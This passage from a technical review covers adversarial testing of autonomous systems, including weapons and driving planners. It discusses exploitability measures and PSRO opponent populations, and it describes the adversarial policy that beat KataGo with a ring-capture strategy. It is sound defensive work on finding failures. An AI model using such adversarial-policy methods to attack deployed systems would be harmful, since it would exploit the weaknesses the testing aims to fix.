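Vinitsky and colleagues explain the difference with a robot that walks east in a crosswind. If the wind in training always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north at every step, and it topples when the wind comes from the south or when there is no wind. With several adversaries pushing in different directions, always leaning one way no longer works and the robot has to walk more carefully.

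The researchers acknowledge that the three adversaries might have been weaker than the single one. To check, they tested the robots with altered friction and no adversary. The one-legged hopper averaged a reward of 472 after training with no adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. This supports their explanation, although the test changed the friction rather than the opponent. The evidence from their four-legged robot is weaker, since it averaged 3,206 after training with one adversary and 3,272 with three.

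### Changing the traffic around a self-driving car

The closest evidence from testing practice comes from driving simulators, where researchers can keep a driving program fixed and change the model of the other road users. Many use nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes its two types of traffic. In one, all road users repeat their recorded movements. In the other, vehicles follow the center of their lane and set their speed with a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), so they can brake for the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react in either type, because the benchmark's designers considered them often uncooperative and hard to model. An adversary's weapon is presumably even harder to model than pedestrians and cyclists are.

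In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a third type of traffic from a model that learned to drive from data. They ran one driving program through eight-second simulations of difficult scenes, changing only the surrounding traffic.

| Surrounding traffic | Collisions involving the tested car |
|---|---|
| Recorded movements, replayed | 1.53% |
| Rule-based vehicles (IDM) | 2.33% |
| Learned vehicles that don't react at each step | 8.92% |
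| Learned vehicles that react (an earlier model, Nexus) | 1.75% |
| Learned vehicles that react (Peng and colleagues' model) | 1.45% |

The highest rate is about six times the lowest, although the driving program was the same throughout. Replay did surprisingly well, perhaps because the tested car had little time to stray from the recording in eight seconds. The rule-based (IDM) vehicles caused more collisions than the replayed ones even though they react, so reacting to the wrong things can evidently be worse than not reacting. Peng and colleagues explain that IDM vehicles respond only to the vehicle directly ahead, and they show one that sticks to the center of its lane at a junction and cuts into the tested car's path.

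Changing the traffic also changed which driving programs looked best. Peng and colleagues scored each program from 0 to 100 on a mixture of safety, comfort and progress. These are four of the results on difficult scenes:

| Driving program | Score in rule-based traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus learning) | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
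| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |

The two PDM programs led in rule-based traffic but fell behind both learned programs in learned traffic. In a random selection of scenes, they led in both kinds of traffic, though by less in learned traffic.

Peng and colleagues argue that the rule-based programs had benefited from simplified traffic. PDM-Closed is built on the same IDM formula that drives the rule-based vehicles. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *When Planners Meet Reality*, that passive, rule-based traffic can hide a program's deficiencies and bias rankings, because IDM vehicles can't react to a car in the next lane.

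But the learned traffic may have its own bias toward programs that drive like the human in the recording, because Peng and colleagues' model controls only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car and replays the rest from the log. When they replayed the human driver's path, it scored 68.80 in rule-based traffic and 85.85 in learned traffic. The ranking depends on the traffic model, and we can't tell from this experiment which ranking would hold on a real road.

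Some systems are much less sensitive to the choice of traffic model. On another set of nuPlan scenes, the program in *CaRL* scored 93.87 with replayed traffic and 93.12 with reactive, rule-based traffic. However, neither kind of traffic is hostile. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) is better suited to showing the effect of hostile traffic, because it runs each driving program on the same difficult scenes, first among ordinary learned vehicles and then with up to two of them turned hostile, and changes nothing else.

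Most driving papers that report "transfer" change the system under test, not the opponent. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated videos of hostile drivers and tested four driving models on them. All four did worse, and the average collision rate of one, VAD, rose from 0.26 to 7.05 percent. They conclude that hostile behavior that works against one model often works against others. *CCFM* (2026) reports collision rates of 51.6, 36.1 and 46.4 percent for three driving programs in its generated scenarios. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) also compares three programs.

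These studies test several systems against the same opponent, which fills in one column of a cross-play matrix with systems in the rows and opponents in the columns. A military with one weapon and an unknown adversary needs a row, which shows how one system performs against many opponents. When a hostile maneuver defeats every driving program, the failures may be due more to the maneuver than to any of the programs, especially if no driver could have avoided the crash. Xu and colleagues discard scenes in which the tested car's original recorded path would lead to a collision, while *CCFM* doesn't separate avoidable collisions from the rest.

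### What a sample of opponents can establish

A row of a cross-play matrix can also support a statistical claim, provided testers draw the opponents at random. Suppose they draw 20 opponents independently from some distribution, test the system against each, and see no failure. Let p be the share of opponents in that distribution against which the system fails. The chance that all 20 tests pass is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance drops below 5 percent when p exceeds

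1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The testers can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the system fails against no more than about 14 percent of opponents drawn from the distribution, which is a weak guarantee for a weapon. To lower that bound to 1 percent, they would need to test 299 opponents without a failure. If one of the original 20 had caused a failure, the bound would have been about 22 percent.

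The calculation counts opponents, not runs, so a thousand runs against one opponent count as one draw. Twenty copies of an opponent with slightly different settings aren't 20 independent draws from the opponents an adversary might build. Even 20 opponents trained separately by one method sample only the policies that method tends to produce. If the outcome against the same opponent varies from run to run, testing each opponent once bounds only the chance of failure in a random run against a random opponent, and some of the 20 might still cause a failure in another run.

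The distribution from which testers draw opponents matters most. Suppose they draw the opponent's multiplier evenly from between 0.3 and 0.9, and run each simulation long enough to catch slow runaways. The system with a multiplier of 1.2 fails against anything above 0.83, or 11 percent of that range, so 20 draws will miss the failure about 9 percent of the time. If the testers draw from between 0.3 and 0.8 instead, the system will pass every test, however many opponents they try, but an adversary that answers with 1.5 will still push it past the failure level. An adversary may search for a policy that works rather than pick one at random from the testers' distribution. Researchers did this kind of search when they trained an opponent specifically to beat a superhuman Go program.

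## Exploitability as a measure of the worst opponent

*Exploitability* measures how much worse a policy does than equilibrium play when each faces the opponent that plays best against it. Testers don't have to guess that opponent's policy beforehand, because finding it is part of the calculation. Researchers mostly use the measure for two-player zero-sum games such as poker.

The *value* of such a game, v\*, is a player's average score when both sides play equilibrium strategies. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least v\* on average against any opponent. A policy π that falls short of equilibrium scores less than that against its best response, b(π), and the shortfall is

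δ(π) = v\* − v(π, b(π)),

where v(π, b(π)) is the average score of π against b(π).

In rock-paper-scissors, the value is zero. The earlier player, who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, breaks even against an opponent that always plays rock. The best response to this policy is to always play paper, which beats it by an average of 0.25 a round, so its shortfall is 0.25. Testers who assumed an opponent that always plays scissors would see the policy win an average of 0.25 a round and rate it above the equilibrium strategy, which averages zero against every opponent.

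*NashConv* adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's policy stays the same:

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [max u_i(π′_i, π₋ᵢ) − u_i(π)].

Here π is both players' policies together, u_i is player i's average score, π₋ᵢ is the other player's policy, and the maximum is over every policy π′_i that player i could use. NashConv is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, and Lanctot and colleagues interpret it as a distance from one. If both players use (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides NashConv by the number of players and calls the result exploitability, which is 0.25 in this example. Lanctot and colleagues use "exploitability" for the undivided sum, so published figures can differ by a factor of two.

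In a zero-sum game, the two players' values cancel in the sum, so researchers can compute NashConv without knowing v\*. Testers with a single system can measure its score against its worst opponent, but they need v\* to calculate the shortfall, and v\* is generally as hard to compute as an optimal policy.

### Why a measured value is a lower bound

In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does so with linear programming, an optimization method. According to Timbers and colleagues, an exact calculation takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker, which uses a deck of six cards. But the calculation has to cover every situation the game can reach, so it is impractical for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ of them.

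In large games, researchers use reinforcement learning to train an opponent that approximates the best response. If that opponent is weaker than the true best response, the measured exploitability is too low.

Timbers and colleagues measured how far their estimates fell below the true value, using simple poker policies whose NashConv they could calculate. One policy, in a simplified version of Texas Hold'em, matches every bet and never raises. Its true NashConv is 2.33 big blinds per game (a big blind is a forced bet), but their trained attacker found only 1.61. An older method, a shallow search with a hand-written poker rule, found 2.31. Against a policy that acts at random, whose true NashConv is 8.80, the trained attacker found 8.71 and the older method only 5.69.

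The older method did well against the calling policy because its hand-written rule assumes that the opponent will always call. An attacker can therefore contain an opponent model too, so testers are safer with several attackers than with one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three best responses by different methods, keeps the most successful, and still describes the result as a lower bound.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their own version of the chess program AlphaZero. The attacker learned to beat an early version, but not versions with at least twice as much training. They believe it never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. The fully trained program could still be beaten. Even with search, it couldn't beat the ordinary chess program Stockfish above level 5.

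A strong opponent is also a poor substitute for a best response. A near-equilibrium poker policy, playing against a policy trained by a common reinforcement learning method, won only 30 percent of what a best response could have won. The trained policy had a NashConv of 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of random play. An equilibrium strategy protects its own player but isn't specifically designed to exploit the opponent's mistakes, so a system can do respectably against a very good opponent and still have a serious weakness.

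### Exploitability of a population

A player with several policies can mix them by choosing among them at random. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines *population exploitability* as the lowest exploitability of any mixture of the available policies.

Suppose each player in rock-paper-scissors has only two policies, always rock and always paper. The safest mixture plays rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, and loses an average of a third of a point per round to either paper or scissors. The population exploitability is therefore 1/3. Adding an always-scissors policy lowers it to zero, but adding a policy that tosses a coin between rock and paper leaves it at 1/3, because the player could already mix them that way.

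The best responses in this calculation can be any policies in the game, so the result doesn't depend on which opponents the researchers have collected. Several earlier measures of a population's diversity depended on the collected opponents, because they compared policies by their scores against them. Yao and colleagues prove that a population can become more diverse by those measures without becoming less exploitable.

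A population can have low exploitability and still be a poor set of test opponents. A population containing only the equilibrium strategy for rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of zero. But that strategy gets an average score of zero against every system, including one that always plays rock, so testers who used it would never discover that flaw.

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, divide the exploitability of a pair of strategies into what the players could gain from policies already in the population and the *discovery gap*, the extra they could gain from policies outside it. If both players have only rock and paper, they settle on paper, and neither can gain by switching to rock. But either player could win every round with scissors, so all the exploitability is in the discovery gap.

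A weapon that passes every test against a library of modeled adversaries may have zero exploitability within that library but high exploitability against opponents outside it. More runs against the same library can't reveal this gap. An exact best response to the weapon would measure it, while a trained best response gives only a lower bound.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines.

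The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Testers have at least that much access to their own system, so they can run this kind of attack without an opponent's software.

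The adversary would have learned little from losing every game to a superhuman opponent, so it started against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. After reaching the latest version, it trained against that version with increasing amounts of search.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo with search switched off, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the attack against the patched program and got an adversary with a completely different strategy. Trained with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, this adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at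 which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. Even at ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. The results are therefore circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, with the amateurs beating the adversary, the adversary beating KataGo and KataGo beating the amateurs.

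If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the players take turns going first, equilibrium play averages zero. With an attacker winning 97.3 percent of games, KataGo's shortfall is at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. But a program that resigned every game would have a shortfall of 1, and Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong player with one subtle weakness can score just as badly. They suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs.

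Wang and colleagues also ran their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low partly because the adversary kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and used the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Other people later used the strategy against several more programs.

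The human games are especially useful to testers because they change the opponent but keep the same system, and they show that the weakness didn't depend on the adversary's exact moves. As far as Wang and colleagues know, the targeted search found a weakness that nobody had exploited since KataGo's release in 2019, even though many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it.

A trained attacker can also win on a technicality. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to beat their version of AlphaZero at Go by exploiting the way computers score the final board. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win. Testers who found a similar loophole when testing a weapon would have to ask whether a real adversary could use it or whether it exists only in the simulator.

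### Defenses and retrained attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against an improved version of KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring attack.

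*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. For the first, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the second, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the blindness to rings. They then trained new adversaries to attack each defended program.

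| Defended program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after more such practice | Another retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | The last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | A new adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
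| The same | The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped, but none stopped every new attack. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65 percent win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27 percent at 65,536 visits. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and human players would find the differences minor.

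Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against new ones too. Most of the computing power would go into finding those attacks. In their nine rounds of training, the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power to train as the defender.

The same thing has happened outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. After the network was trained on the attacks, the original attacker's success rate fell from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, but a new attacker found a different weak point. When engineers repair a weapon after a failure search, rerunning the search with the old opponent therefore mostly confirms that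 they fixed the old failure, and they need to train a new opponent against the repaired weapon to look for others.

### When the opponent gains nothing from a failure

In Go, KataGo loses whenever its opponent wins, so a search for the opponent that beats it most often is also a search for its failures. In an escalation, both sides can lose, so exploitability can fail to identify the worst opponent, because that opponent may lose too.

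Suppose a system never shoots first, and its opponent can either hold fire or fire a warning shot. The system's designers are choosing between two policies. One answers any shot with a full salvo, which sets off a runaway exchange, and the other answers with a radio warning. The table gives the payoffs, with the system's listed first.

| System's reply to a shot | Opponent holds fire | Opponent fires |
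|---|---|---|
| Full salvo | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Radio warning | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |

The opponent's best response to the salvo policy is to hold fire. If it does, neither side can gain by changing its policy, so NashConv is zero. But the failure set contains every opponent policy that fires even once, whether out of aggression or because of a faulty sensor. With the radio warning, an opponent holding fire could gain 1 by shooting, so NashConv is 1. However, no opponent can start a runaway. Exploitability is therefore lower for the salvo policy, even though testers should worry about that policy most.

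An autonomous weapon with a fixed policy will fire the salvo after the shot, even though it would then lose less by sending a radio warning. Many analyses in game theory exclude equilibria of this kind because the threat is empty when a player can reconsider, but that reason does not apply to a fixed policy.

Even when each side has its own payoffs, exploitability still counts only what a side could gain for itself. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) gives attackers and defenders of computer networks their own payoffs and defines exploitability as the larger of the two sides' possible gains, which is a sensible way to check for an equilibrium.

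### The highest failure probability

Testers can instead measure failures directly. Let M be the set of opponent policies they allow. The *worst-case failure probability* of a system with policy π is

F(π) = max P(failure | π, μ), over all μ in M.

In the example, F is 1 for the salvo policy and 0 for the radio warning, provided that M includes an opponent that fires.

This measure is related to exploitability through a zero-sum game in which the opponent scores 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. F(π) is how often the system could fail. The system's shortfall in the game is F(π) minus the lowest F that any system could achieve, which is the part of F(π) that a better system could avoid. If an allowed opponent can swerve into a car's lane too late for any driver to react, F is 1 for every driving program, but a program that is otherwise perfect has a shortfall of zero.

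F depends heavily on M. For the earlier system that answers with 1.2 times its opponent's action, in simulations long enough to catch slow runaways, F is 0 if M contains only opponents with fixed multipliers up to 0.8, but 1 if that limit is raised to 0.9. Testers no longer have to pick one opponent, but they must decide which opponents to allow, including whether to allow those that would ruin themselves to cause a failure. F also doesn't show how many opponents cause failures, since one is enough to raise it to 1.

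Estimating F takes many runs because testers have to search for the worst opponent and also estimate how often the system fails against each candidate. If a candidate causes a failure in 1 percent of runs, testers need about 9,900 runs to get the standard error down to a tenth of the failure rate. A hundred such candidates would take nearly a million runs. If the failure occurs only once in 10,000 runs, one candidate would take about a million.

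Training the candidates takes even more computation. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialized chips for a day to train an attacker for a large game such as Go, and the ring adversary took over 2,200 days of graphics-processor time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that needs less computation. It searches for situations in which an agent plays badly instead of training an opponent. This may find weaknesses quickly, although testers would still have to check whether an allowed opponent could bring those situations about.

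An attacker that is rewarded only when the system fails may also never receive a reward to learn from, as in the chess experiment. Testers can reward near misses, as adaptive stress testing does, or train the attacker first against a weakened version of the system, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

The estimate will be too low if the search misses the worst opponent, but it can be too high if testers report the worst result they saw. Suppose 100 opponents each have a 1 percent chance of making the system fail in any run, and the testers run each one 100 times. There is an 84 percent chance that at least one will cause four or more failures and seem at least four times as dangerous as it is. Testers can correct this by running the apparent worst opponent again and using only the new runs for their estimate.

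## Opponent populations and policy-space response oracles

An *opponent population* is a set of opponent policies that testers use together, usually with a weight on each. Testing against a population can reveal failures that testing against only one member would miss. For example, the earlier safeguard that hands control to a human stops the runaway against the 1.5 opponent but not the slower runaway against the 0.9 opponent, so testers need to include both.

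### Where the opponents come from

The simplest way to get a population of opponents is to write the policies by hand. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) tests players of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs that people wrote for international competitions. One always plays rock, another plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's last move, and the competition winners keep a large set of predictors and use whichever is working best. In games of 1,000 throws, one tested player won by 135 points a game on average but lost by 614 to the opponent it did worst against, so testers need to look at the worst result as well as the average. Hand-written opponents also contain only behavior that their programmers thought of.

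In self-play, a policy trains against its current self, and researchers can build a population with little extra work by saving a copy from time to time. The old copies are useful because a learner can forget what it has learned. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who evolved competing programs built archives to preserve traits, because a trait that seemed useless at one point could become useful again later. But saved copies come from a single training run and probably share its blind spots.

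Researchers can also repeat the training with different random seeds, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with their adversaries for walking robots. This takes little extra work, though separate runs may produce nearly the same policy.

To push the policies apart, many researchers add a diversity bonus to the training reward. The new policy β then maximizes

u(β, σ) + λ · diversity(β),

where u(β, σ) is its average score against the opponents σ, and λ sets the size of the bonus. *Behavioral diversity* measures how differently the new policy acts from the existing ones. *Response diversity* measures how different its scores are against the same opponents.

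Neither measure counts failures. Opponents that answer with 0.2 and 0.8 times the system's last action behave very differently, but the system with a multiplier of 1.2 is safe against both. Opponents with multipliers of 0.82 and 0.85 behave almost identically, but only the 0.85 opponent causes a runaway, given enough rounds. Testers who want diverse failures would do better to reward an opponent for causing a failure unlike those they already have.

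### The PSRO loop

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) is an algorithm that builds a population by repeatedly training a new policy to beat a mixture of the existing ones. Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in the same 2017 paper as their laser-tag experiment. An "oracle" is any procedure that returns a best response. The loop runs as follows:

1. Each player starts with at least one policy. Lanctot and colleagues used a single policy that acts at random.
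2. A simulator plays every pairing of the players' policies many times and records the average scores in a payoff table. Later rounds need only the pairings that involve a new policy.
3. An algorithm called a meta-strategy solver uses the table to give each policy a weight, which is the probability of playing it. These weights are the *meta-strategy*.
4. For each player, reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy, with a fresh draw for each episode.
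5. The new policies join the population, and the loop returns to step 2. It stops after a set number of rounds, or when a new policy gains almost nothing.

If σ is the other player's meta-strategy, step 4 looks for the policy π′ that maximizes

E[u(π′, μ)], with μ drawn from σ.

The opponents don't learn during this step, so an ordinary single-agent algorithm can do the training.

If the weights are a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table and no player can gain by switching to an exact best response, they are also an equilibrium of the full game. A trained response may fall short of the best response, so its failure to gain is weaker evidence. Bighashdel and colleagues call the result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning that no better response was found with the computing power available.

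In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only "always rock" and the solver picks the equilibrium of the table:

| Round | Policies in the table | Meta-strategy | Best response | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any policy | 0 |

The meta-strategy becomes the equal mixture only when all three policies are in the table. Until then, it loses every throw to its best response. Scissors isn't in the table yet in round 2, so the solver doesn't select the safer mixture of rock and paper described earlier.

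The meta-strategy can even become more exploitable from one round to the next. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options. The second beats the first by 1, and the third beats the second by 2 but ties with the first. If both players start with the first option, they add the second and switch to it completely, which raises NashConv (the total that the players could gain by switching to best responses) from 2 to 4. Playing the first option two-thirds of the time and the second one-third would have lowered it to 4/3.

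Their "anytime" version of PSRO looks for this safest mixture by training a best response while it adjusts the weights. If the best responses are accurate, exploitability never rises much between rounds. This is useful when the computing budget may run out before the loop finishes, which is a risk for nearly everyone working on large games.

Adding every policy is easy in a game with three policies but hard in larger games. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that for any solver that uses only the payoff table, any starting policy and any number N, there is a game with N policies in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N. This is a worst case, and many games need far fewer policies. McAleer and colleagues also found that they could often speed up the loop by adding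 a policy that acts partly at random, since one such policy can replace several deterministic ones.

### Double oracle, fictitious play and iterated best response

Several older methods are versions of PSRO that differ in the weights they put on the opponent's policies:

| Method | Weights on the opponent's policies |
|---|---|
| Iterated best response | All on the newest |
| Fictitious play | Equal weight on every response so far, counting repeats |
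| Double oracle | A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table |

The rock-paper-scissors run above used the double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum developed in 2003 to plan actions when an adversary controls the costs. PSRO extends the method to games too large for computing exact best responses, and it allows opponents to be weighted differently than in a Nash equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, iterated best response keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, because each new policy has to beat only the one before it. Fictitious play responds to the average of all earlier policies and does approach the equal mixture, but slowly. After rock and paper, the best response to half of each is paper again, so fictitious play adds paper at least twice before it adds scissors.

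Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, show how such repeats can mislead. In a game with three options, fictitious play seemed to improve in a round that added no new policy, because the weights on the existing ones had shifted. They argue that researchers should compare populations by what the whole set of policies can do, using the same measure for each method. A falling failure rate could likewise mislead testers if it comes from new weights on the same opponents.

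### When a failure search needs PSRO

If the system under test is frozen, finding its worst opponent is a single-agent problem and testers don't need PSRO. The population on the system's side has one member, so the first best response is already the worst opponent, provided that training finds it. *Dynasto* (2026) takes this approach, training a hostile car against a fixed driving controller with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in episodes of at most 40 steps. It then replays the hostile car's recorded actions while searching for other starting conditions that lead to failures. As usual with replay, the hostile car no longer reacts to the controller during this second search.

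PSRO becomes worthwhile when engineers revise the system after each failure. Many developers already alternate between attacking a system and repairing it. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adds the failures it finds to a ship planner's training scenarios. It also describes 2017 work by Pinto and colleagues that trained a controller and its adversary in turn. *SPHINX* (2026) retrains driving software on its original data plus newly generated failure scenarios, then uses the revised software's failures to generate the next set.

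If testers don't keep a population of opponents, such a cycle can bring back an old failure. For example, a drone might fire a warning shot whenever another drone locks its radar onto it. Testers train an opponent that provokes shots by locking on repeatedly, and the exchange escalates out of control. Engineers release a second version that ignores radar locks, but a newly trained opponent locks on, fires, and destroys the drone before it responds. The third version answers locks with warning shots again. It survives the newest opponent, so testers who kept only that opponent would approve it, even though it would fail against the first.

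The other reason to use PSRO is that it produces opponents that respond sensibly to what they expect to face. An adversary will design its system to counter the weapons it expects to face, and the designers of those weapons in turn planned for what they expected of the adversary. PSRO imitates this process if each side trains for its own goals.

A loop adapted for testing would keep two populations, one of system versions and one of opponents. Testers would start with the current system and a few hand-written opponents, including at least one that shoots first. They would then run a failure search against each opponent, holding that opponent's policy fixed. The payoff table would record how often each version fails against each opponent and how each side scores on its own goals.

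Next, testers would train two new opponents. The first would pursue the adversary's goals against a mixture of the system versions that the adversary might expect to meet, including old ones still in service. The second would try to make the latest version fail. Testers would search for failures against both. If either opponent exposed a failure, engineers would repair the system, and testers would test the new version against every opponent collected so far. They would stop when several separately trained opponents had exposed no new failures.

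Testers should use the weights only to choose which opponents new policies train against, not which opponents to search. An equilibrium can give zero weight to an opponent that causes a disaster. For example, an opponent that shoots would have no weight against the earlier system that answers any shot with a full salvo. If testers allocated searches in proportion to weight, they would never run the search that ends in a runaway.

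Searching against every opponent in the population takes a lot of computation. If the population starts with one opponent and gains just one each round, and engineers revise the system every round, 20 rounds take 1 + 2 + … + 20, or 210 searches. Testers can save effort by first rerunning the starting conditions that caused earlier failures, then repeating the full search only if the new version passes.

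Bighashdel and colleagues list many applications of PSRO, including decision-making in air combat beyond visual range. Finding good tactics is a different goal from finding failures, though, and most PSRO experiments measure exploitability.

### Laser tag with a population

Lanctot and colleagues used a parallel version of PSRO to see whether a population makes agents less dependent on their training partners. In the standard loop, each new policy must learn much of the game from scratch, and each round can start only after the last one ends. The parallel version, called *deep cognitive hierarchies*, fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at the same time. Agents at level 0 act at random. A policy at each higher level trains against a mixture of the other player's policies from its own level and those below, using saved copies that are reloaded periodically. These copies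 are slightly out of date, so the method gives up some accuracy for speed.

The measure was the one from their earlier experiment, the share of the score that agents lose when they play with partners from another training run:

| Laser-tag map | Loss after ordinary paired training | Loss with ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Middle | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Largest | 71.7% | 15.0% |

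On the largest map, three levels cut the loss to 24.6 percent and five levels cut it to 15.6 percent, so the last five levels added little. The average score with unfamiliar partners rose from 5.71 to 15.90, while the score with familiar partners fell only from 20.15 to 18.72.

These agents chose among their levels at random, with probabilities set by the meta-strategy. With only the top-level policy, the loss was 14.7 percent on the smallest map and 27 percent on the middle one, both clearly worse than with the mixture. On the largest map, the loss was 11.8 percent, slightly better than with the mixture.

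The strangers in this test came from other runs of the same method, so the results don't show how the agents would do against an opponent that someone had built differently. There is some evidence on that from Leduc poker, the six-card game mentioned earlier, where PSRO and its parallel version scored better against a fixed set of opponents than a neural-network form of fictitious play did. The fictitious-play policies eventually became less exploitable in the two-player game, however. Lanctot and colleagues think that training against particular opponents taught the PSRO policies to recognize opponents' flaws. That skill matters more in a test opponent than being unexploitable.

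### New versions in 2026

Zhang and colleagues change how the population grows. Their method, Global PSRO, trains several candidate policies against different mixtures of the population's existing policies. A standard solver chooses one mixture, and the rest are random. For each candidate, the method estimates how exploitable the population would be with that candidate added, then adds the one with the lowest estimate. It also adds the best response it trained while making that estimate.

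In 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards at the same time to win prizes, Global PSRO had an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for standard PSRO and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. Each method used the same number of simulated steps. In smaller games, picking among the candidates at random removed much of the gain, which suggests that the selection matters more than the variety of candidates.

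In the same Goofspiel test, a diversity bonus lowered exploitability for three of the four solvers, but standard PSRO ended at 0.211 with the bonus, no better than without it. Testers could borrow Global PSRO's selection step by training several candidate opponents and keeping the one that exposes the most failures that the other candidates don't. Global PSRO applies only to two-player zero-sum games, because population exploitability is much harder to compute in other games.

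Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, attack the cost of the payoff table. With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 simulations per combination, the tenth policies alone require

(10⁴ − 9⁴) × 1,000 ≈ 3.4 million

simulations, while training one best response takes about 10,000. With two players, the same formula gives only 19,000, so the table matters most when testers simulate several forces at once.

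The method estimates an approximate payoff table from games played during training and keeps only a fixed number of policies. When the set is full, it finds the equilibrium of this table, sets aside the policies that have weight in it, and repeats this with the remaining policies until none are left. It then removes the policy with the least weight in the last group. Removing the policy with the lowest average score would be simpler, but could discard the only one that beats a strong opponent. For example, the ring adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

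This method performed at least as well as standard PSRO and was faster. Standard PSRO took 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel, 2.58 times in Leduc poker and 6.23 times in three-player Goofspiel. A limit of about 30 policies worked in these games. When the limit was too small or policies were removed at random, the set lost important policies and results got worse. A failure search should keep any opponent that caused a failure, even if it is otherwise weak.

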